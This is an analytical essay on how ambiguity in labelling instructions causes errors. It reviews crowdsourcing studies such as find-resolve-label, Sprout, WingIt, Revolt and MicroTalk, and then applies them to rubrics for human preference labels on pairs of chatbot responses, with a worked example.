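### Why tags worked better than pictures

Tags differ from random examples in both the cases chosen and the way they are presented. Pictures of ambiguous cases raised accuracy over random examples by just under 8 points on average, although accuracy fell slightly on task 3b. Replacing those pictures with tags added another 3 to 4 points, and tags did better than pictures on all six tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing ambiguous cases.

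A tag probably helps because it shows how far the ruling extends. A worker who sees a stone dachshund marked "no" has to guess whether the owner is excluding statues, garden ornaments or dachshunds, but the tag "statue" makes the reason clear. Pictures and tags together worked better than tags alone on only two tasks. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that some of the pictures may have been poor examples of their concepts.

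### Which rulings carried over to new cases

The researchers also broke down the results of task 1b by category. Workers had seen rulings on some categories but not on others, which gives some idea of whether a ruling helps with cases it doesn't mention.

| Category in task 1b | Intended answer | Ruling shown? | Random examples | Pictures | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves, foxes and similar animals | Yes | Yes | 14.8% | 44.4% | 74.1% |
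| Robots | No | Yes | 25.9% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Statues | No | Yes | 29.6% | 92.6% | 88.9% |
| Cartoons | No | Yes | 57.8% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Stuffed toys | No | No | 22.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dog-like objects | No | No | 59.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Other unseen ambiguities | No | No | 82.2% | 75.6% | 80.0% |

Accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22.2% to 100%, even though nobody told the workers how to label them. Accuracy on dog-like objects, such as a dog-shaped cloud, rose from 59.3% to 100%. The workers seem to have concluded from the rulings on robots, statues and cartoons that only real animals count.

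The last row appears to cover the miscellaneous pictures, such as hot dogs and the written word "dog". Unlike in the other rows, accuracy here was highest, at 88.9%, when workers saw no examples. The researchers treat all three unseen categories as evidence that workers can extend a ruling, but only two support that. The evidence is also limited, since the percentages fit a single picture of a stuffed toy and three of dog-like objects, each judged by nine workers.

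Labels for wolves and foxes were the hardest to fix. Showing workers pictures of ambiguous cases raised accuracy by about 30 points, compared with 74 for robots and 63 for statues. Tags raised it by about 63 points, but a quarter of the labels were still wrong. When workers saw both pictures and tags, accuracy was only 48.1%. There is no obvious reason for this, and it may be chance, since there were probably just three such pictures.

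The researchers attribute the errors to workers not knowing enough to tell wolves and foxes from dogs. This doesn't fit task 1b, where the owner wanted wolves and foxes labelled as dogs, because a worker who mistook a wolf for a dog would have given the right answer by accident. The workers who got it wrong more likely recognised the animal but missed the ruling, or didn't take it seriously because it is odd to be told that a fox is a dog.

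### Weaknesses of the experiment

The researchers acted as the task owner. They invented the intents, chose which cases to rule on and sorted the test pictures into categories, so they never had to decide a case they hadn't thought through. They also drew some of the test pictures from the Find stage. The rulings therefore suited the test unusually well. In a real project, workers might flag cases that never come up and miss others that come up often. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that what workers find online matches what the dataset contains.

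There was also no comparison with an owner who had listed some hard cases alone, and random examples are an easy standard to beat. The results suggest that rulings on ambiguous cases help, but not that crowd workers have to find those cases. The main evidence that crowd workers are needed is the Chihuahua example, which is a single anecdote.

Each accuracy figure is consistent with 324 judgements, nine for each of 36 pictures, with the other four pictures presumably used as examples. If those judgements were independent, a difference of less than about five points could easily be chance. Judgements by the same worker or of the same picture are not independent, so the real margin is wider. The gains on tasks 2b and 3b are well within that margin, but those on 1b and 2a are probably too large to be chance.

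The paper contains no significance tests because the researchers thought the sample was too small, and they describe the results as indicative. They were more confident in their 2021 preprint, where they wrote "we show" that crowd workers can find useful examples. They changed this to "initial evidence" in the final version. Other researchers will struggle to check the numbers because at least part of the original data was permanently lost.

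### Five conditions behind the result

Find-resolve-label worked for labelling dog pictures because unclear instructions were causing the errors, workers could spot the gaps, the owner could rule on them, the rulings generalised to new pictures, and labellers followed them. The gain will probably be smaller in a project that doesn't meet all five conditions.

**Unclear instructions cause the errors.** With random examples, workers on task 1b correctly labelled 98.6% of the pictures in clear categories but 41.7% of those in ambiguous ones, where even the majority vote of nine workers was wrong. Nearly all the errors were therefore the kind that a ruling on those categories could fix. It is hard to know how common this problem is. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), which describes a toolkit for crowdsourcing conversations, cites a review of 56 crowdsourcing tasks in which 28% had incomplete, unrelated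 or ambiguous instructions. But reviewers can easily miss ambiguity, because a question like "Is there a dog in this image?" seems clear unless they think of a case such as a dog statue.

A larger experiment supports the link between unclear instructions and errors. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people judge whether 100 building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. They randomly gave each person a vague standard (access without help from another person), incomplete rules or full rules. Only the full rules said that a doorstep of up to 2 cm was acceptable and that a ramp had to have a handrail. Accuracy was 74.9% with the vague standard, 76.8% with the incomplete rules and 85.6% with the full rules.

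The researchers had based the correct answers on the full rules, so the other two groups were like labellers who hadn't been told the full policy. Most of the improvement came from adding the missing details, which suggests that a ruling has to be specific to be worth adding. But Laux and colleagues took their rules from German building codes and guidance, not from cases that workers had flagged.

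Workers can spot ambiguous cases in a familiar subject such as dogs, because most people know enough to think of a difficult example and can usually find a picture of it online. They can't search the web in the same way for examples from a private dataset or a specialist field.

A language model can search for ambiguous cases in place of crowd workers. In *Co-DETECT* (2025), a model labels 500 to 1,000 texts using an expert's draft instructions, rates its confidence in each label and explains what makes the uncertain cases unclear. A second model groups similar cases and proposes a rule for each group, and the expert decides which rules to add. Ten people tried the system, five of whom were co-authors of the paper. Nine thought it could reveal cases they hadn't known about, but four worried that it was missing some.

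Rubric owners may find it harder to decide ambiguous cases than the researchers did. The researchers could decide whether something counted as a dog with a click because they had settled in advance what they wanted. Rubric owners often haven't, and *Co-DETECT* points out that even experts may struggle to put what they know into words.

Rulings also have to be worth the effort. Laux and colleagues apply an argument from the economics of law that a precise rule takes more work to write than a vague standard but only has to be written once. The extra work is worthwhile when similar cases come up often. When cases are rare and varied, it can take less work to leave each decision to whoever handles the case. For example, a ruling on statues will be useful throughout a large collection of dog pictures, but a ruling on whether gold or silver makes a better gift may never be needed again.

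**A ruling on one ambiguous case can settle others.** The owner of the dog tasks didn't need a separate ruling for stuffed toys, because workers could infer one from the ruling on robots. Rulings may generalise less well in other subjects. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), which draws on interviews about labelling data for self-driving cars, quotes one interviewee as saying "Edge cases defy standardisation". The interviewee added that attempts to define them only uncover more exceptions.

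*Co-DETECT* tries to avoid narrow rules by having the model look at 10 to 20 similar cases before proposing a rule, since groups of fewer than five tended to produce rules that were too specific. The paper then tests the longer instructions with a language model, GPT-4.1, as the labeller. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, rose from 0.21 to 0.25 for hate speech and from 0.28 to 0.30 for negative emotions. It rose from 0.03 to 0.33 for positive emotions, where the original instructions had hardly worked at all. The rules evidently carried over to some extent, though two of the three gains are small.

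**Using rulings assumes that labellers follow them.** The examples of the wolves and foxes and the wheelchair entrances give reason to doubt this. The full rules stayed on the screen beside every picture, but about 14% of the labels were wrong. Workers who could also earn a bonus for accuracy did only slightly better, with 86.7% of labels correct. Workers also took about 15% longer per picture with the full rules than with the vague standard.

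Longer instructions can also make no difference. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, had 864 people outline surgical instruments in images from keyhole operations. Expanding the instructions from 168 words to 446, with descriptions of uncommon cases, had no significant effect. A third version included pictures, some of them showing rare cases. With this version, the odds of a severe error, such as missing an instrument completely, were 0.37 times the odds with the shortest version. It was also longer, at 961 words, so the pictures may not explain all of the improvement.

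This is almost the opposite of the result from the dog-labelling task, where a word or two worked better than a picture. The tasks may explain the difference, since someone tracing a blurred instrument needs to see what to look for, while someone looking at a statue of a dog only needs to know whether statues count. The dog workers also had only a few short tags to remember. An owner who keeps adding rulings will produce a much longer document, and labellers may not read all of it.

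## Other ways of revising instructions from workers' feedback

Pradhan and colleagues did not compare find-resolve-label with other ways of finding gaps in instructions. *Prototype Tasks* (Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues, 2017) had a few workers try out a draft task and comment on it. *Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) ran a larger trial and had workers propose edits to the instructions. *WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018) let workers ask about the instructions during the job. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) had workers label everything first, then left the task owner to rule on the disputed items.

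| Method | When workers report confusion | Who settles it | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find-resolve-label | Before labelling, using examples from the web | Owner | Accuracy to intent |
| Prototype tasks | In a small trial | Owner | Which results owners preferred |
| Sprout | In a trial on a few hundred items | Owner | Experts' ratings of the instructions |
| WingIt | During the job | Owner, or the worker's best guess | Accuracy to intent |
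| Revolt | After a first vote on each item | Owner, one group of items at a time | Accuracy of the labels |

The last column matters most, because an owner's satisfaction with the results of a revised task and an expert's approval of the new instructions don't measure accuracy to intent. There was little evidence of any kind when these researchers began. Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, noted that experienced owners had published plenty of advice on designing tasks, but few studies had tested how particular features affected the results.

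### Owners change their minds

All five methods rely on the owner knowing what they want, or at least being able to decide. But Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) found in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* that a person's idea of a category such as "spam" or "travel website" changes as they see more examples. The researchers call this concept evolution.

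*Better Machine Learning Through Data*, a set of slides on this work, describes a test in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave the same label 81.7% of the time and changed about 37 labels each. Careless mistakes, which could explain some of the changes, should shift labels in both directions about equally. For six of the nine experts, significantly more changes went in one direction than the other, which suggests that their idea of the category had changed.

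The researchers' remedy, structured labelling, lets people put items under "yes", "no" or "maybe", collect similar ones into named groups, and move a whole group when they change their minds. People labelled more consistently with it than with ordinary labelling, and Amershi, one of the researchers, reports that they also preferred it.

This complicates any plan to settle ambiguous cases early. An owner who rules on foxes before looking at the data may rule differently after seeing 200 pictures, and labels that followed the first ruling will then be wrong. Recording which labels depend on which ruling would help. Accuracy to intent can also fall because the intent has changed, even if everyone labels as before.

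### Trial runs

Gaikwad and colleagues' method is the easiest to set up. Three to seven workers do the task on a few inputs and fill in a feedback form. The owner then revises the task before launching it in full.

In their field experiment, seven experienced owners each designed three tasks. Workers had to sort ten websites by their stance on legalising marijuana, copy out the part of a web page that answered a search query, and summarise a YouTube video. The researchers privately gave the owners the results to aim for. After the owners revised their designs, the researchers ran the original and revised versions on Mechanical Turk and assigned workers to them at random. The owners then compared pairs of results without knowing which version had produced each. They preferred the revised version's results 51 times and the original's 31 times.

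The difference is statistically significant, but the test treats the 82 choices as independent when they came from only seven people. The experiment also had no comparison group of owners who revised their tasks without feedback, so a second look at the draft may explain part of the improvement. The interface and accessibility accounted for 49% of the feedback, so gaps in the instructions were not the workers' main complaint. The experiment is good evidence for trying out a task before launch, but weaker evidence for ruling on ambiguous cases.

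The marijuana task did contain one such case. A newspaper might report neutrally on a court decision in favour of legalisation, and workers could reasonably label the page either "pro-legalisation" or "neither". A trial will reveal that problem only if its sample includes such a page, which is a serious limitation for small trials. If 1% of the items in a dataset are ambiguous in a particular way, the chance that a random sample of n items contains none of them is 0.99ⁿ. That is 90% for a sample of ten, 61% for 50 and 5% for 300. Searching the web for examples, as Pradhan's workers did, avoids this limitation but may turn up cases absent from the dataset.

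*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much disagreement can remain after a trial of about 50 items per dataset. The team built seven datasets of 1,500 items each, with guidelines adapted from real commercial work. Ten professional labellers first worked through the trial items and raised questions. The team gave a single answer to each question and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten then labelled each item independently.

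| Text dataset | Categories | Fleiss' kappa | Items on which at least four of five agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of bill | 31 | 0.84 | 86.1% |
| Medical terms | 22 | 0.82 | 61.1% |
| Social media posts | 15 | 0.45 | 44.8% |
| Privacy of health information | 2 | 0.39 | 80.1% |

Kappa for the three image datasets ranged from 0.56 to 0.81. The guidelines for social media posts were by far the longest, at about 27,500 characters, yet those posts had the least agreement in the last column. This doesn't show that the revisions failed, because the researchers didn't measure agreement before making them, and harder tasks tend to need longer guidelines.

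Ke and colleagues believe that the remaining disagreements reflect real difficulty, not unclear rules. They argue that unclear rules would scatter the labels at random, whereas all five labellers chose different categories on only about 1% of items. But an ambiguous case often has just two plausible answers, so the labellers would split between those two. In the privacy dataset, five different labels are impossible because there are only two categories.

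One of their own examples looks like an ordinary gap in the guidelines. Labellers had to classify a payment to a "leisure tea house". The food and dining category includes beverages, while culture and leisure includes bars and rooms for chess and cards. Three labellers chose food and dining, and two chose culture and leisure. The owner of the guidelines could have settled the question with a sentence, whereas more knowledge of tea houses wouldn't have helped the labellers.

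### Having workers edit the draft

Bragg and colleagues' tool, Sprout, uses a larger sample and asks workers what is wrong with the instructions. Some workers label the sample using the owner's first draft. The software picks out items that seem confusing, for instance because workers disagreed, and other workers decide whether the draft allows more than one correct answer for each. A worker who thinks it does adds a rule for that kind of item, such as pictures of a toy bird. A worker who thinks the answer is clear turns the item into a test question and explains the answer.

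The software groups the suggestions by theme and puts the most common confusions first. The owner reads them and rewrites the instructions. New workers then take a short tutorial and must pass test questions before they start. Workers who propose a rule also say how they would label the items it covers, but the software discards those answers because the owner decides how to label the items.

Asking people to flag ambiguity can miss some cases, because several workers sometimes agreed that a test question was clear and then gave conflicting answers. Sprout therefore counts such items as ambiguous too. A project that relies on flags could catch some of these cases by having two people label each item in a sample and comparing their answers, even where neither reported a problem.

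To test Sprout, the researchers recruited 11 students to act as task owners, eight of whom had run crowdsourcing tasks before. Each had 18 minutes to improve the instruction "Is this an image of a car?" and another 18 for "Is this a website about travel?", with 300 items to look through for each. They used Sprout for one task and structured labelling for the other. Two crowdsourcing experts, one of whom co-wrote the paper, then rated the instructions from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool the owner had used. They gave higher ratings to instructions that dealt with more kinds of ambiguous item.

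| | Sprout | Structured labelling | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cars, first expert** | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.11 |
| **Cars, second expert** | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| **Travel websites, both experts** | No difference | No difference | 1.0 |

A p-value of 0.11 means that a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in nine if the tools were equally good. The researchers call this weakly significant and say they would need a larger sample. Each group had only five or six owners.

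Ratings did not rise with the length of the instructions. With Sprout, owners wrote about 50% more for the travel task and cited nearly twice as many examples, but the experts rated the instructions no higher. For the car task, the ratings improved even though the instructions did not get longer. Both patterns could be due to chance, but longer instructions don't necessarily cover more cases. The travel task, where ratings did not improve, involved reading, so it is closer to judging chatbot responses than the car task, which involved looking at pictures.

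Bragg and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the labels because they had no answer key. Each owner had their own idea of what counted as a car or a travel website. The researchers had considered giving every owner the same definition, but an owner could have copied it into the instructions, which would have made the tool unnecessary. Pradhan and colleagues avoided this problem by playing the owner themselves, but that made the rulings unrealistically easy. Any experiment that measures how accurately labels match the owner's intent faces the same choice.

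Most owners preferred Sprout, and one praised it for making the confusing cases easy to find. About half said they would use both tools. One wanted to start with structured labelling so that the workers' ideas wouldn't influence her own. That worry is reasonable if owners' ideas change as much as Kulesza and colleagues found.

### Answers from the owner, or workers' best guesses

WingIt is for owners who would rather post rough instructions at once and fix them along the way than delay the real work with a trial run. A worker who runs into a problem can ask a question or edit the instructions directly, but either way must also guess what the owner wants. In one version, the owner confirms or corrects the guess within three minutes. In the other, the worker carries on as if the guess were right, and later workers see it as part of the instructions unless the owner steps in.

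Manam and Quinn planted 65 ambiguities in 34 web-search tasks. One task was to find the release date of "the Harry Potter movie", although there are several Harry Potter movies. They assigned 304 workers at random to five conditions.

| What workers could do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Edit the instructions, with a reply from the owner | 63.7% |
| Ask a question, with a reply from the owner | 62.7% |
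| Ask a question, then follow their own guess | 41.2% |
| Edit the instructions, then follow their own guess | 40.2% |
| Neither ask nor edit | 39.2% |

Having the owner reply raised accuracy by more than 20 points. Without a reply, the chance to ask or edit made no significant difference. According to Manam and Quinn, workers could identify most of the ambiguities but often chose the wrong answer. For example, workers asked for the price of an iPhone gave it in rupees in India and in dollars in the United States. Right guesses helped the workers who came later, but wrong guesses misled them, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

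This is better evidence for having the owner decide ambiguous cases than the dog experiment, which did not compare the owner's decisions with the workers' own. It suggests that finding an ambiguous case helps little unless someone with authority decides it.

The median task took 173 seconds when workers waited for the owner's reply and 136 seconds when they followed their own guesses. The researchers again played the owner, and they presumably had the answers ready because they had planted the ambiguities.

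More than a third of the answers were wrong even when the owner replied. Manam and Quinn expect accuracy to reach 100% once workers have cleared up all the ambiguities in a task, but their experiment was too short to test this. The percentages are consistent with three answers per task in each condition, so few workers could have benefited from an earlier worker's question.

### Ruling after a first round of labels

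Revolt starts without detailed instructions. Workers vote on the label for each item. When they disagree, they explain their votes, read one another's explanations and sort the disputed items into categories. The owner then decides how to label each category. In a project on pictures of cats, workers might group all the cartoon cats together, and the owner could accept or reject the whole group at once.

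The owner therefore rules only on cases that are in the data, and can change a ruling later by relabelling the group. Chang and colleagues found that Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines, although it cost more than ordinary labelling. Workers who collaborated also produced more accurate labels at a lower cost than workers in a version without collaboration.

Bragg and colleagues point out that workers have to explain and categorise every disputed item, which would be too expensive for a large dataset, whereas clearer instructions help with every item that follows. They also note that Chang and colleagues simulated the owner's decisions, so the results don't show how well real owners would cope with the categories.

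Chang and colleagues tried having workers read the explanations and vote again, without involving the owner, and found no gain. This is surprising at first, because people often improve their answers on a second attempt. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), people answered a question and then saw it again with an earlier answer, either their own or someone else's. They received no other information, but their average scores improved on all three tasks.

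| Task | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice maths (accuracy) | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Questions about the order of events (accuracy) | 38.2% | 40.0% |
| Judging a film rating from a review (squared error, lower is better) | 2.43 | 2.00 |

Each of these tasks had a recorded answer, and the material contained at least some clues to it. Someone who has misread a maths problem can find the mistake by rereading it, but rereading can't reveal whether the owner of a cat dataset wants cartoons if the instructions don't include that information. Tao and colleagues make a similar argument about language models, whose second attempts mostly failed to improve on their first. They reason that revising an answer without outside information can't reduce uncertainty about the right one.

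The size of the human gains is uncertain. As a comparison, Tao and colleagues had the models answer without seeing an earlier answer, but they report no such test for people, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or extra time. The gains contrast with Schaekermann and colleagues' finding that a second look alone didn't help.

### More labels or better information

An owner could spend the money for any of these methods on extra labels instead. Whether that is wise depends on the kind of mistakes workers make. If workers make mistakes independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of five will be right about 84% of the time and a vote of nine about 90%. But extra labels make a wrong answer look more certain when the instructions mislead most people. If each worker is right only 40% of the time, a vote of five will be right about 32% of the time and a vote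 of nine about 27%.

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) compared the two ways of spending money. Workers decided whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. Some rules were unintuitive. For example, workers could assume that anyone who had held national office in a country had lived there, but not that someone had lived in the city where they worked. The researchers chose 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard.

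In the MicroTalk procedure, a worker answers the question and may have to justify the answer. A worker whose answer conflicts with an earlier justification reads it and can switch answers. Each step cost 5 cents, the same as an ordinary label. The researchers simulated hiring workers on budgets of up to $1.20 per question.

With ordinary labels alone, the answers settled after three or four workers. Accuracy reached 58% with a majority vote and 64% with a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers. It never exceeded 65%, because most workers gave the same wrong answer. MicroTalk reached 84% for the same money. At 40 cents a question, it already led 77% to 64%.

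That advantage depended on screening workers. In an early prototype, almost as many people abandoned a correct answer because of a bad argument as adopted one because of a good argument. The researchers therefore kept only workers who had written relatively complex justifications on at least four of five practice questions. Without this filter, MicroTalk did no better than ordinary labels at 30 cents a question. The simulated budget didn't include the cost of the practice questions or the excluded workers.

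Another reason for caution is that the correct answer to all 20 questions was "yes", so anything that made workers more willing to say yes would have raised accuracy. Arguments may also help less than this experiment suggests. In its main test of individual workers, those who wrote and read arguments were 71% accurate, and those who only answered were 59% accurate. *Cicero*, which describes a later system, puts the gain from earlier argument systems on this kind of task at 6.8 points. Workers using Cicero debated in real time, and their accuracy rose by 16.7 points.

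Arguments succeeded in MicroTalk but failed in Revolt, probably because MicroTalk's workers had a written rule to appeal to. One sentence mentioned "Bush and his secretary of state", and a worker correctly argued that only a president would have one, so Bush must have lived in the United States. Most people had missed this answer, although it followed from the rules. In an ambiguous case, workers can argue indefinitely about what the owner might want. Schaekermann and colleagues observed that earlier studies of this kind mostly assumed that every disagreement could be resolved.

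Buying more labels therefore makes sense when mistakes are scattered, and arguments are better when most people overlook something in the rules. If the rules don't contain the answer, the owner has to supply it. A small trial can help the owner tell which problem they have. If the majority usually agrees with the owner, more labels will probably help. If it keeps giving the same wrong answer, the owner should check whether the instructions contain the right one.

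Rulings also have a cost advantage in large projects. Bragg and colleagues paid three workers to review each of 300 items, at 5 cents an image and 7 cents a website, for a total of $45 for the cars and $63 for the websites before any platform fees. If an owner wants three labels on each of 10,000 images at 5 cents a label, the labels will cost $1,500, and the $45 of feedback adds 3%. For 500 images it adds 60%, and it may be cheaper for the owner to check the disputed images personally. Justifications don't get cheaper in the same way, because workers have to write new ones for each disputed item.

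These sums leave out the owner's time, which neither team priced. Bragg's owners spent up to 18 minutes on each set of instructions. WingIt promised workers a reply within three minutes, so an owner would have to stay on call throughout the job.

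## Applying the method to pairs of model responses

Teams that train reward models already test their instructions, answer labellers' questions and revise the text, but there is little evidence that they collect ambiguous pairs before labelling starts and decide how to label them. Two of the conditions behind the dog result are also harder to meet with pairs of responses, because gaps in the instructions take longer to spot and a decision about one pair may not apply to the next.

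### What human-feedback projects have documented

In an early attempt to train a summarising model on people's judgements, labellers thought the model's summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe how they tried to avoid the same disagreement. Their labellers read a Reddit post and chose the better of two summaries.

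The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labellers to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. New labellers did paid practice comparisons, and for some they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later they could ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours or talk to a researcher by video.

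This is close to find-resolve-label, since the owners learned about unclear cases before writing the instructions. But they found these cases through disagreements rather than by searching for ambiguous pairs, so they would have missed any gap that everyone filled in the same way.

The team came closer to flagging ambiguous cases in advance in a separate task, in which labellers scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They wrote instructions, had a few labellers try them out to catch remaining confusion, and answered the labellers' common questions in an FAQ. Under the finished instructions, a summary with any detail that isn't in the post can score at most 5 for accuracy, and anyone unsure when to give a 6 should check the FAQ. However, the team used these scores to evaluate finished models, not to train the reward model.

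The instructions for comparing summaries were looser. They listed six qualities in rough order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no "hard and fast rules" for trading these off, and labellers were expected to learn how through practice and feedback. That can work for people who stay on a project for months, but newcomers can't look up trade-offs that are recorded only in other people's feedback.

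On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The task therefore had several owners with somewhat different intents, so labellers could hardly have matched them all. Agreement between researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that owners can settle most of their differences on the pairs they discuss, but not that discussion improves agreement on new pairs. Before ruling on ambiguous cases, a team should decide who makes the final ruling.

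Later projects kept this close contact. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second labeller often gave detailed comments on the first labeller's work, and the first could reply. Labellers and researchers also exchanged feedback on Slack.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a revision that looks much like a ruling. Labellers on the InstructGPT project originally marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The team dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. The team made these changes after labelling had begun, so some prompts have no labels for some questions. Finding the problem in advance would have avoided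 these gaps.

Labellers on the project also marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. That figure measures how often users' requests were unclear, not how often the instructions failed to settle a comparison.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues added rules for new kinds of task to the guidelines of an earlier dataset. Labellers had to penalise responses in the wrong language, and to check whether code had enough comments and followed an established style. Labellers' questions may have prompted these additions, but that is a guess.

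Labellers may also have followed rules that nobody at NVIDIA wrote. On general, science and coding tasks, where the vendor Scale AI managed the labellers, most labels were clear preferences for one response. On multilingual tasks, managed by Translated, another vendor, labels clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labellers to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. The coding and multilingual prompts came from the same source, which slightly favours the first explanation, under which a vendor was in effect making rulings on the owner's behalf.

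Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, searched papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2022. Of 677 papers with human evaluation, 202 (29.84%) released their guidelines. Trained students found defects in 77.09% of the 227 guidelines the researchers collected, most often ambiguous definitions and unclear rating scales. Some guidelines had no rule for edge cases, such as two summaries of equal quality.

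The students judged the guidelines by reading them, so it is unclear how many of the defects led to bad labels. These were also academic evaluations. Companies that train commercial reward models have less reason to publish, so some may already flag ambiguous pairs before labelling without having reported it.

### What changes when the item is a pair

A labeller looking at a picture of a stone dog only has to decide whether statues count as dogs. Two responses can differ in many ways at once, so the labeller has to decide which differences matter most.

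Stiennon and colleagues give a randomly chosen example. A dog owner has tried many flea treatments and only Comfortis works, but the owner has read about severe side effects and asks for advice. Summary A includes the worry about harming the dogs but wrongly describes the fleas as resistant to Comfortis. Summary B includes the request for information about Comfortis but wrongly states that nothing has worked. Each summary has a factual error and leaves out something useful, so a rule that essence matters more than accuracy hardly helps a labeller choose between them.

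Ruling only that Summary A wins wouldn't help much either, because labellers couldn't tell which difference had decided it. The dog workers had a similar problem with pictures that had no tags, but there are far more possible reasons for preferring one summary to another. The owner needs to give the reason along with the winner. It would also help to edit one response until the pair differs in only one respect, and then rule on the edited pair.

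Six criteria form 15 pairs that can conflict. Stiennon and colleagues call the balance between length and coverage an arbitrary decision. To limit its effect, they used only posts whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words) long, but their model still learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the share of comparisons that its summaries won against human-written ones by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Part of the model's apparent success therefore depended on a trade-off that the instructions had left open.

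Ambiguous pairs are also harder to find, because nobody can search the web for two responses from an unreleased model. A project has to sample pairs from its own model or have people write them. Sampled pairs resemble the data labellers will see, but a small sample will miss rare gaps. Writers can aim for them, but may produce pairs that would never come up.

Either way, the owner has more to read. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average conversation is 2,638 characters long and the average response is 1,695. A conversation with two responses is therefore about 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading. An owner with 100 flagged pairs would need nearly seven hours just to read them. If only a third were useful, as in the dog study, about four and a half of those hours would be wasted.

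The responses also change as the model trains. The first reward model in the Reddit project learned from two kinds of comparison, both involving summaries from a single early model. The fourth learned from more than 40 kinds, many involving summaries from models trained on the scores of earlier reward models. Some later pairs were harder to judge. The researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between an early model's summary and a human one, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning. Rulings based on the first batch could miss the distinctions that matter most by the end of training.

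Stiennon and colleagues put the same kind of comparison into most batches to check whether labellers' standards were drifting, and the results stayed roughly constant. A team that adds rulings could use this check to see whether a new ruling has changed labels it was not meant to affect.

Owners' standards can drift too. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a model's outputs. Users grade some outputs, and the software picks the checks that best match their grades. Users needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a user had seen.

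This resembles the concept evolution that Kulesza and colleagues found, but with web pages the owner can look through the whole collection before deciding. With a model in training, the next batch of responses doesn't exist yet. It is therefore safer to rule on real responses than on imagined ones, and a short round of flagging with each new batch makes more sense than one long round at the start.

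### A worked example

This example is purely illustrative. A company is collecting preference labels for a general-purpose chatbot, and its draft rubric is short:

> Choose the more helpful response. Responses should be accurate, complete and concise. If neither is better, mark a tie.

Before the main labelling begins, a few labellers look through sampled pairs of responses and flag three that the draft rubric doesn't settle. The rubric's owner picks the better response in each pair and explains why.

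| User's request | Response A | Response B | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to descale a kettle | Four correct steps | The same steps and a paragraph on how limescale forms | A wins, because the user didn't ask for the background |
| Five novels set in Lisbon | Five novels, one of which doesn't exist | Four real novels | B wins, because a gap is better than an invention |
| A cover letter cut to 150 words | 148 words, without the applicant's voluntary work | 190 words, with nothing left out | A wins, because the user set a limit |

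The owner then turns the reasons into general rules and adds them to the draft:

Background that the user didn't ask for counts as extra length, unless leaving it out could cause harm. Leaving something out is better than including something false or breaking a limit set by the user.

The ruling on the kettle didn't include the exception in the first rule. The owner added the exception after realising that the rule would otherwise penalise a warning not to mix descaler with bleach.

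Suppose a user asks for three museums in Vienna that open on Mondays. One response names two that do. The other names three, but one is closed on Mondays. Under the second rule, the shorter list wins, even though the flagged pair was about novels. Labellers still have to check the opening hours, which makes the comparison difficult but not ambiguous.

Another user wants compound interest explained in under 20 words. One response takes 18 words but describes simple interest by mistake. The other is correct but takes 30 words. The rules don't settle this pair, because they rank leaving something out as better than making a false statement or breaking a limit, but don't rank those two faults against each other.

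The owner could add that breaking a limit is better than misleading the user. That would rank all three faults, so labellers could settle a conflict between any two without a separate ruling. Such a ranking saves a lot of work when a rubric has many criteria.

But a ranking ignores how large each fault is. A correct 300-word answer would beat an 18-word answer with a trivial mistake, which is probably not what the owner wants. The owner could add an exception for slight faults, as OpenAI did in its InstructGPT rubric. Labellers would then have to decide which faults are slight, so the rubric would still be ambiguous, but less so.

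The owner might also change their mind about the first rule. If the chatbot learns from these labels to leave out every explanation, the owner may see its clipped answers and decide that some background was helpful.

### Using models to look for gaps

Language models can read a rubric much faster than people. Ruan and colleagues tested whether models could identify which of eight types of defect a guideline had. The best method had an F1 score of 0.58 across all guidelines and 0.54 on those from published papers, and it cost about two cents per guideline. In one case, a model wrongly flagged a guideline as having no rule for texts containing random words.

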